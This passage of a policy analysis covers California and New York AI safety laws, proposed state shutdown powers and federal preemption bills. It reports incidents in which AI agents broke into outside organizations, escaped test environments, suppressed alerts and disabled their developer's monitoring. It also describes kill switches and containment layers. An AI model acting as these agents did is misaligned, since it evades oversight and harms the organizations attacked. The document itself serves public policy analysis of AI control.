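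- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Legislators narrowed the list of reportable incidents as the bill moved forward. Some categories came to cover only events that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy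 committee.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority with jurisdiction, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES, so a company could probably meet the 24-hour deadline by calling the FBI, and the governor might hear nothing until the 15-day report arrived.

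Cal OES must review every report from a developer. It may pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymized summary each year. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Cal OES says these are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. These risk summaries could be valuable, since the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal.

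Members of the public can file reports too, though Cal OES does not have to review them. Hugging Face could have filed one on July 16, when it disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. Cal OES could then have passed the details to every large developer.

SB 53 does not let Cal OES order a developer to do anything. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a serious gap and argued that a government that learns from reports that a catastrophe is imminent also needs legal authority to respond. A report would still give a governor good evidence for an emergency declaration. But large developers that fail to file one risk only a lawsuit from the attorney general and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and other developers risk neither.

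### Would the 2026 incidents count?

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state concluded the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody was physically hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group EncodeAI, told KQED that the attack was the first very big example of an AI system breaking out in ways its creator did not intend.

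| Incident | Best argument that the developer had to report it | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | They also attacked OpenAI's own networks, which might count as deceiving the company to get around its controls | No, according to the state |
| Anthropic's models break into three organizations, from April | Weak, because the company had told the models they were in a simulation | No |
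| OpenAI's agents breach an Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI had lost control of them, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Agents working inside OpenAI suppress alerts and disable monitoring, disclosed in October | Close to the law's wording on deceiving the developer | Possibly, if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Deception is the only category that does not require actual harm, so it is the only one likely to produce a report before a disaster. It is also the hardest to apply, because lawyers could argue for weeks over whether an agent that disabled a monitoring tool had deceived anyone or just broken something. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one about those agents.

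Because OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, California had to ask for information about it. Attorney General Rob Bonta had served the company with an investigative subpoena by October 2 (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By mid-November he had filed a lawsuit accusing it of stonewalling (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). A mandatory report would have given the state a basic account of the attack much earlier, even if the company had fought over every other document.

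### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) began as a broader bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. California enacted its own law first, that September, but had traded away safety and liability provisions, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

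Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. They amended it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the new definitions closely follow California's, an attack like July's would probably fall outside New York's law too.

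New York's reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has years of experience with this kind of rule, since banks already have 72 hours to tell it about serious cyberattacks, but it does not run emergencies. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass a developer's report to the people who coordinate the National Guard and the highway patrol, while New York's office would have to call another agency first.

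### The shutdown duty that Newsom vetoed

Two years before the Hugging Face attack, California almost required AI developers to be able to shut down their models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version they controlled. Cloud companies renting out enough compute to train such a model would have needed a similar ability to cut off the customer.

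The duty had limits. A developer had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and it did not have to stop copies outside its control, including open-weight models that other people had downloaded. The bill did not let any official order a shutdown, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. Eight of California's members of Congress had intervened, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Pho. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, now says the veto was a mistake.

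The events of July support Wiener on reporting more than on shutdowns. OpenAI could already stop its test runs and did so once it noticed the problem, but it lacked an earlier warning. SB 1047 would have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", even if no one was injured. Under that wording, OpenAI might have had to report in late May, when one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

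SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty. One draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to keep that ability, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

### From the September order to the November report

Newsom returned to the idea on September 18, 2026, when the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state AI law by November 16. The agency had to consider whether a "kill switch" for frontier models, continually checked by independent organizations, was technically feasible and would work, and whether to add loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones, to the list that developers must report. The order did not create a power to shut anything down, because it instructed only the state's own agencies.

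The agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on November 18 after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. According to the Governor of California, the experts were technology executive Jason Goldman and scholars Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report recommends a shutdown power but leaves much of its design to legislators.

| Question | What the report recommends | What a bill would still have to settle |
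|---|---|---|
| When may the state act? | In an emergency, when the developer refuses to contain a dangerous system | How serious the danger must be, and how long the developer has to respond |
| Who gives the order? | The state, with no official named | Which official, and who acts if that person can't be reached |
| When does the order take effect? | Immediately | Whether it can cover only part of what a model does |
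| Who reviews it? | A court, after the order takes effect | How soon, and how much evidence the state needs |
| Can the developer comply? | The developer must show in advance that it can shut a model down | How often to test this, and under what conditions |

Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state could use this power only if a company had refused to act. Under that condition, the state could not have used it in July, because OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its alert went off. The power would matter if a developer disputed that its model was responsible or decided that a lucrative product was worth the risk.

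Refusal is hard to define because few companies would say no outright. They would more likely say that their engineers were investigating. A bill could set a deadline, for example by treating a developer as having refused to contain its system if the system is still attacking someone four hours after the state's notice. The bill should also cover a developer that nobody can reach.

It makes sense for the governor to sign the order, because the governor already commands the agencies that would enforce it. For the first few hours, though, the director of Cal OES might be a better choice. Developers already send their reports to that office, and its staff could check a developer's claims before contacting the governor. A bill could let the director issue an order that lapses after a day unless the governor confirms it.

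Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, had expected the report's kill switch section to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by what it said about how emergency shutdown powers should work. His comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' reactions.

### Layers of containment

The phrase "kill switch" comes from industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. Unlike a refinery, which is in one place, a large AI model runs on many machines in several states, so the guide covers what a switch could mean at each level of an AI system, from the hardware up.

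The state's report likewise recommends several layers of containment instead of a single shutdown switch. A developer might start by suspending one customer's account. If that failed, it could stop the model from browsing the internet or running code while still letting it answer questions. After that, it could withdraw the model from customers, stop every copy, and lock the weights so nobody could restart it. The state should normally ask for the smallest step that ends the danger.

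The next orders would go to cloud companies, which can suspend a developer's rented machines if the developer will not. Orders to power and internet companies would come last, because they would also cut off everyone else in the building. All these companies would want clear legal protection, so a bill should say when they must obey and shield them from lawsuits when they do.

Requiring developers to prove in advance that they can shut a model down may be more useful than the power to order a shutdown. An engineer who has practiced withdrawing a model from every site can do it in minutes, with or without an order. Tests of this ability should assume that the model will resist, because agents inside OpenAI were able to disable the company's monitoring, and a shutdown tool is useless if an agent can disable it in the same way.

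Independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety, would do the checking. California passed laws in September on certifying these organizations and registering AI auditors. But Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the certification criteria, so routine checks are unlikely to begin before the second half of that year.

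The organizations also need to be independent of the companies they check. Rif Saurous of the AI testing nonprofit METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The report suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting the companies hire them, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

### Reports within 48 hours

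The November report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expanding what developers must report. The wider definition matters more in a fast-moving incident. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack one day after linking it to its own tests, so a 48-hour deadline would have made no difference. If developers had been required to report agents that reach the internet without permission, the state could have been warned about six weeks before the attack.

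OpenAI took several weeks to tell Australia's Medicare about the breach. Under the proposed rule, Cal OES would have known within two days. Medicare might also have found out sooner, although Cal OES would still have had to contact Australia.

The companies are examining tens of thousands of questionable episodes. If a wide definition required developers to report each one within 48 hours, the serious cases would be easy to miss. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists triage of incident reports among the choices that will shape California's system for years. One solution would be to require a 48-hour report when a model reaches any computer outside the company without permission, and a monthly count of everything less serious.

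Developers would still control much of the evidence, so the November report would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. In an emergency, a protected contractor who notices that a company is hiding an incident might be willing to call Cal OES that night.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

The report also recommends a standby power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors without human input. The state would not have to set a limit now, but developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research. The Governor of California described a power to cap the practice, though Bullock joked that the state was banning it.

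This power is meant for a developer whose systems are improving faster than its staff can check them. It would do little about an attack already under way. The disclosures would give officials a baseline, and a sudden jump from it could justify asking questions before anything went wrong. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, wants verification organizations to make this kind of monitoring their first priority.

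A cap on automated AI research would be difficult to enforce. Engineers at AI developers use AI for ordinary programming every day, and officials would have to decide when that becomes automated research. A company could also move the work to a data center in another state, although California could still regulate what the company's staff in San Francisco do.

### The case against a state shutdown power

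An official could stretch words like "dangerous" and "emergency" to cover an unpopular product or a chatbot that gives offensive answers. Legislators could prevent this by listing the conduct that allows a shutdown order, such as an AI system breaking into computers, copying its own weights to outside servers, or disabling safety monitoring. A list might miss a new kind of danger, but the governor could still use general emergency powers in that case.

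The order would also take effect before a judge had heard from the company. A developer that the state wrongly shut down could lose customers within hours, and winning in court a month later would not bring them back. The Constitution allows the state to act first in an emergency if it offers a prompt hearing afterward. California should go further and make every order expire after about three days unless a judge extends it. It could also compensate a company when a court finds that the state had no reasonable basis for the order. Otherwise the state would probably owe nothing, which would give it too little financial reason to avoid careless orders.

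Political misuse is a more serious worry than the report's supporters acknowledge. Newsom will probably run for president, and he announced the recommendations with an attack on President Trump. A future governor could use these powers to threaten a company whose executives had funded an opponent, or one whose chatbot had embarrassed the state. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute has warned that fear of catastrophic AI could make emergency powers routine. Short expiry dates and a published statement of the evidence would provide much of the same protection as requiring two officials to sign each order, without slowing the response to a real emergency.

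A shutdown can also hurt people who rely on the model. If a hospital chain uses it to check drug orders, switching it off on a Saturday night could injure patients. Legislators could borrow SB 1047's rule that whoever shuts down a model must weigh the disruption to critical infrastructure. They could also require developers to keep a list of customers that provide essential services and to maintain an older model those customers could switch to. The disruption would vary greatly between incidents. For example, stopping the unreleased model behind most of the damage in July would have inconvenienced nobody outside OpenAI.

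A company that expects a report to lead to a shutdown has a reason not to file one, or to decide that nothing reportable happened. The refusal condition reduces that incentive because a developer that reports an incident and contains it would not face a shutdown order. This is a good argument for keeping the condition, even if it sometimes makes the state wait a few hours.

### Where the developers stand

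About a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that the request followed the company's own hacking incidents. After Bonta sued in November, OpenAI told Boone that it would work with Bonta's office on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry", which would also bind its competitors.

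Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company welcomed the November report for advancing the discussion of issues such as independent evaluation, CalMatters reported. Before joining Anthropic, Cuéllar helped write the Carnegie report on SB 53.

Neither statement commits the company to obeying a state order it thinks is wrong. Legislators should ask both companies how quickly they could stop every copy of a model, and have someone check the answers.

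### A commission created by voters

A proposed ballot measure would also have let voters directly create a regulator, the California AI Safety Commission, which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office described as a new independent body. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the official summary from February, says the commission would have seven appointed members with specified expertise. Companies would have to submit safety plans and notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities, and the commission could issue emergency orders.

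A permanent commission would know each company better than a governor's office that deals with AI only in a crisis. But seven commissioners would be harder to reach at night than one official, unless the commission let its chair act alone. Its work would also extend far beyond emergencies. The California Attorney General's *AI Worker Protection* measure lists mass job losses, along with physical harm and damage to infrastructure, among the harms that would bring a system under regulation. The commission would first have to write that threshold into regulations, which could take a year or more.

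The measure has not become law. California gives supporters of an initiative 180 days from the official summary to collect signatures, and that period ended in early August for this measure.

### What happens after December 7

Legislators could not introduce a bill to create the shutdown power until they returned to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law", along with independent verification and full incident reporting. He did not say who would hold the authority or what would trigger it.

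Under the state constitution, legislators normally cannot act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, so hearings could not start before early January. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats have held that many seats in recent years, so Becerra could get the power by spring if his party stayed united.

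AVERI urged California's governor to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting. Those powers are broad, but they do not require developers to prepare for a shutdown, and the fine for disobeying an emergency order is tiny. A short urgency bill could fix both problems in January and leave the harder questions about standards and auditors for later in the year.

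## Where federal law stops a state

California's governor could have a shutdown power designed for AI by spring. The first developer to receive such an order would probably ask a federal judge to block it, arguing that federal law overrides it or that the US Constitution forbids it. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute regulating frontier models, so the developer would have little federal law to cite. Several bills would change that, and a president could also issue an emergency order that contradicts a governor's.

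### Three kinds of preemption

Valid federal law can displace state law in three ways:

- Express preemption: Congress writes a ban on state rules into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.
- Field preemption: federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves states no room, as with radiation safety at nuclear power plants.
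- Conflict preemption: nobody could obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. In 2000 the US Supreme Court stopped an injured driver from suing Honda over a missing airbag, because a federal rule had deliberately let carmakers choose other restraints.

Whether federal law overrides a state's rule can depend on the state's reason for it. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until someone found a way to dispose of their waste, because it accepted that the state's concern was economic and not about radiation. An order to an AI company would also be more likely to stand if the state's aim were to stop break-ins, which states have always punished, than if the state were objecting to the model's design.

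Courts traditionally assume that Congress does not mean to displace states' police power unless it makes that purpose clear. In 2016 the Supreme Court declined to apply that assumption to a statute with an express preemption clause, so the wording of any such clause in an AI bill would matter a great deal.

Only the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and federal actions authorized by statute can preempt state law, so a president cannot cancel a state law merely by disapproving of it.

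### What the December 2025 executive order does

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, arguing that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. No statute gave him the power to void those laws, so the order relies on lawsuits and limits on federal funding.

The executive order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list the state laws the department considers onerous, and threatened to withhold part of a $42 billion broadband program from states with those laws. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws. The order also called for a federal bill to override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of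 AI.

The funding threat would hardly affect a governor during a weekend attack, but it could affect legislators deciding whether to create a shutdown power. California's share of the broadband program is about $1.9 billion, although the order puts at risk only the money left after building networks. The legal basis for the threat is weak because the Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending. In 2025, federal judges blocked the administration from attaching immigration conditions to transportation grants.

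In an emergency, a governor would have more to fear from the task force, because its lawyers could join a company's lawsuit the day the company filed it.

### xAI's challenge to Colorado

The task force's first case concerned a Colorado law that was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court on April 9, arguing that the law would dictate what its chatbot could say, was too vague to follow and burdened interstate commerce.

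The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, arguing that the law itself discriminated because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. Colorado soon agreed to hold off on enforcement. In May, before any judge had ruled on the constitutional claims, legislators replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The lawsuit was probably not the only reason Colorado retreated, since its legislators had already delayed the law once under pressure from businesses. The case is also a poor guide to emergencies, because Colorado could wait while its law was not yet in force, but a governor trying to stop an attack on hospitals could not agree to a pause. The task force has not stopped California from enforcing SB 53, its law on frontier developers, which was still in force in November when state officials proposed strengthening it.

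### The June draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists the exceptions as "laws of general applicability", common law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

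A state's general emergency statute would survive a federal preemption challenge because it applies to floods and epidemics as much as to AI. A governor's order under that statute would be easier to attack. A company could argue that an order naming one AI developer is a specific regulation, however broad the statute is.

That argument would be weak if the order withdrew a public model, because the draft leaves deployment to the states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also interprets the draft as leaving post-deployment rules in place. The argument would be stronger against an order to stop internal tests like OpenAI's in July, since testing is normally part of development. The governor would have to reply that the order concerned break-ins at other companies, not how OpenAI built its models.

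A shutdown law written for AI would have been more restricted than the old emergency statutes. Because it names AI, it would not have been a law of general applicability, so it would probably have applied only to deployed models.

The preemption clause drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn a floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing the preemption and somewhat strengthening the federal powers.

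### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Co-sponsor Erin Houchin of Indiana cited that week's escape in the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026).

Under the new preemption clause in *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), no state may "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas. These are what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage it, and incident reports. The ban has no expiry date.

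The clause covers a governor's emergency orders because it includes the word "order", but shutting down a model is not one of its three subjects. A governor could therefore still order a developer to shut down a model, whether the company was selling it or only testing it.

The governor would keep the power to stop a known AI system but could lose one of the quickest ways to identify an unknown one, which is almost as useful. Suppose an unidentified system attacked a company, as in July, and the governor ordered every large developer to report within hours whether the agents were its own. The clause expressly covers reports to a state about "loss of control over a deployed model" and other events that bear on catastrophic harm, so a developer would have a good argument for refusing. Police could still use a search warrant or ask the companies to volunteer the information.

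The bill's savings clauses list the state powers it leaves alone. States may still enforce "generally applicable laws, regulations, orders, or other requirements" that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". They may also regulate the people and companies that use AI, as long as "no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" over how they develop, train, evaluate or release models. The bill also preserves laws that protect minors and rules on state governments' own use of AI.

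A general emergency statute fits the first of these clauses well, but an order naming OpenAI fits it badly. An order to anyone operating a system that is breaking into computers in the state would fit better, and would also help the state rebut a claim that it had singled out one company. A judge might still conclude that the order targets one company if it could apply only to that company.

The bill would remove much of what California's officials proposed in November. Its banned subjects would cover the 48-hour incident reports and independent checks, and might cover the duty to prove in advance that a shutdown would work. The shutdown power itself would probably survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. California could argue that the word "new" protects duties it imposed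 before Congress acted, though a judge might read "new" to mean duties beyond the federal ones.

### What states would get in return

The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce within 72 hours. Unlike California's law, it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, this means that any model that breaks out of its test environment must be reported, which would cover the July attack. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and a governor would depend on the attorney general to pass them on.

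The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the reporting system, but the ban on state reporting laws has no such delay. For up to six months, developers might therefore have no state or federal authority to receive their routine incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to a similar gap in audits, because the federal auditing market would take years to develop while preemption would start at once.

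Another weakness of the bill, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, is that nothing ties its ban on state laws to the federal duties that replace them. If a court struck down the disclosure duties on free speech grounds, the ban could remain in force without them. Adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

### A federal shutdown power beside the state's

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, including one that a developer uses only internally. The secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding, and without warning the company if the danger left no time. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, while a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up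 to ten years. California's penalties for disobeying a governor's emergency order are far lighter.

A developer facing a state shutdown order could argue that Congress wanted one official to make these decisions. But the bill makes the federal power exclusive only against "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States, including the President", which does not include states. The bill also lists three subjects for preemption and leaves out shutdowns, which would suggest that Congress meant to leave them to the states.

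The savings clause would not settle the matter, as the Honda case shows. The federal law there had one too, and the court still blocked the lawsuit because it got in the way of a federal choice. A state order would be safest in the first hours, before any federal official had decided anything, and most vulnerable after the secretary had examined the same model and decided it could keep running with safeguards.

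The federal power would also be unavailable in many incidents, because the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The thresholds for casualties and damage would be the same as in California's SB 53, and the July attack probably fell far short of them. In a smaller attack on a few hospitals, a state order might be the only quick way for any government to compel the developer to stop.

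### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate draft

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off users and suspend individual accounts (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The penalty for disobeying could reach $20 million a day.

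The bill's triggers are lower than the FRONTIER Act's. They include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage, a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, and a loss of control. They exclude red-teaming and other structured testing, so a company could argue that an escape during a test does not count. But the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so the government could reasonably reply that the exclusion no longer applies once the model has left that environment.

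Lieu's bill has no general clause about state law and overrides only state open-records laws, for information that companies give the federal government. A governor's order would therefore stand unless it conflicted with a federal one. If the federal government ordered a company to slow a model down and California ordered it to turn the model off, the company could obey both by turning it off. But the bill requires a company under a federal order to preserve the model's weights and activity records, so it would override a governor's order to delete them.

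Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile leading talks on the Senate's own bill, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), drawing on a Reuters story. The draft would make developers responsible for designing against catastrophic risks, let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether "state AI laws" would include an emergency order under an old disaster statute. The power to block releases would also not cover a model that a company never planned to release.

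| Proposal | What it would do to state law | Governor's order to withdraw a public model | Governor's order to stop an internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Three-year ban on laws specific to AI development | Probably survives | Could be blocked |
| FRONTIER Act | Permanent ban on new duties about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Overrides open-records laws only | Survives unless it contradicts a federal order | Survives unless it contradicts a federal order |
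| Senate draft | Overrides state AI laws, with the scope unpublished | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in a House committee in September. Any bill Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November, so their committee chairs will choose which bills move next year, though President Trump can still veto any that pass.

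Congress has little support for preempting state AI rules without federal rules to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). A preemption clause is more likely to pass in a bill that also creates federal duties. State officials who want to keep their emergency powers should ask now for a savings clause that names emergency declarations and orders, because the current drafts leave judges to decide whether those powers are preempted.

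### Orders with effects in other states

Even if Congress does nothing, the Constitution limits state power. Courts read the clause giving Congress power over interstate commerce as also barring states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders' or burdening interstate trade too heavily. Lawyers call this the dormant commerce clause.

The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened an argument AI companies often make, that a state cannot regulate a model that runs nationwide. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and almost all of the affected farms were in other states. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has practical effects elsewhere. The producers lost 5–4 on their separate claim that the law burdened trade too heavily.

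A court can still strike down a nondiscriminatory state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit, and most of the justices in *Ross* preserved that test. A state stopping an attack on its hospitals could cite a very large benefit. The comparison would be closer if the state's order also switched off a model that hospitals in 30 other states were using safely.

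*Ross* also left room to strike down a law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state. California has an obvious connection to a company whose engineers work in San Francisco. If Ohio's governor ordered that company to stop its model worldwide, Ohio's connection would be much weaker. An order to keep the model away from computers in Ohio would be easier to defend, and the company might be able to comply only by stopping the model everywhere.

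A governor who commandeered a data center could face a legal challenge for serving residents first. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not reserve cheap hydroelectric power for its own people. Keeping an AI system running for in-state hospitals while cutting off hospitals across the border would invite the same objection, though a judge might tolerate it for a few days if there was a real shortage of capacity.

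### Free speech

Judges have only begun to consider whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Other judges may disagree, and users may also claim a right to receive what a model writes.

Two Supreme Court cases about nuisance laws show how a governor could avoid most of the First Amendment problem by acting against conduct rather than speech. In 1931 the court struck down an order that had closed a Minneapolis newspaper as a public nuisance, because the state was suppressing it for what it printed. In 1986 the court ruled that the First Amendment did not prevent New York officials from closing an adult bookstore over prostitution on the premises, even though the closure also stopped the owners from selling books there.

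An order to stop a model from breaking into hospitals resembles the bookstore closure. A court would very likely block an order to stop a chatbot for spreading alarming rumors about the attack, because that order resembles the newspaper case. A governor should therefore leave the model's opinions out of the order and, if possible, let the company keep running the chatbot while it disables the tools that the agents are using.

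Orders about model weights are harder to classify. A developer barred from publishing its weights can argue that the state is censoring it. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law regulated what the program did. A state could make a similar argument about weights that let anyone launch an attack. It would need good evidence, since courts are most suspicious of orders that block publication in advance.

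### Federal agencies and federal land

States cannot regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress lets them. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland could not require a postal driver to get a state license. Federal agencies now buy AI services from the same companies that serve everyone else, which complicates a state order to shut those services down.

States may generally apply neutral rules to federal contractors, even if the rules raise the government's costs. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that California could not ban privately run immigration detention centers, because the ban would have given the state control over a federal function. A company could cite that ruling if a shutdown order cut off a military command or a veterans' hospital. The governor could reply that the order applied to every customer. A simpler approach would be to exempt federal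 accounts and ask the agencies to stop using the model themselves. The exemption would fail if the attack came from a federal account, because then only the federal government could act quickly.

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A state's authority over federal land like this depends on how the federal government acquired it. On some parcels the state gave up its authority entirely, so a new state AI law would generally not apply there, even to a private company renting the land. On others, state law applies unless it conflicts with federal law. The rules can differ between parcels on the same site. A state emergency agency should find out which rules apply to each parcel before an incident, because police will not have time to check land deeds during one.

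In either case, the developer's home state could still order the company to withdraw the model without sending anyone onto federal land.

### When Washington gives its own orders

In a serious AI incident, the president might want a model to keep running when a governor wants it off. The strongest tool for keeping it on is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put national defense contracts ahead of other work. The law defines national defense to include emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection. Most of its powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

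In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because the company had refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department did not carry out the threat and instead labeled the company a supply chain risk. The episode shows that officials already see an AI model as something they might requisition.

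A valid order under the act would override a governor's shutdown order, because the company could not obey both. The act also protects companies from damages and penalties for complying with a federal order issued under it, even if a court later finds that order invalid. A developer facing both orders would therefore probably obey the president.

The FRONTIER Act would stop the president from using other laws to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk, but not from ordering a company to keep one running.

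Federal powers over electricity, communications and the National Guard can also override a governor. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in response to a foreign threat, so it would be more useful if a foreign government were behind an attack than if an American company had lost control of its own model.

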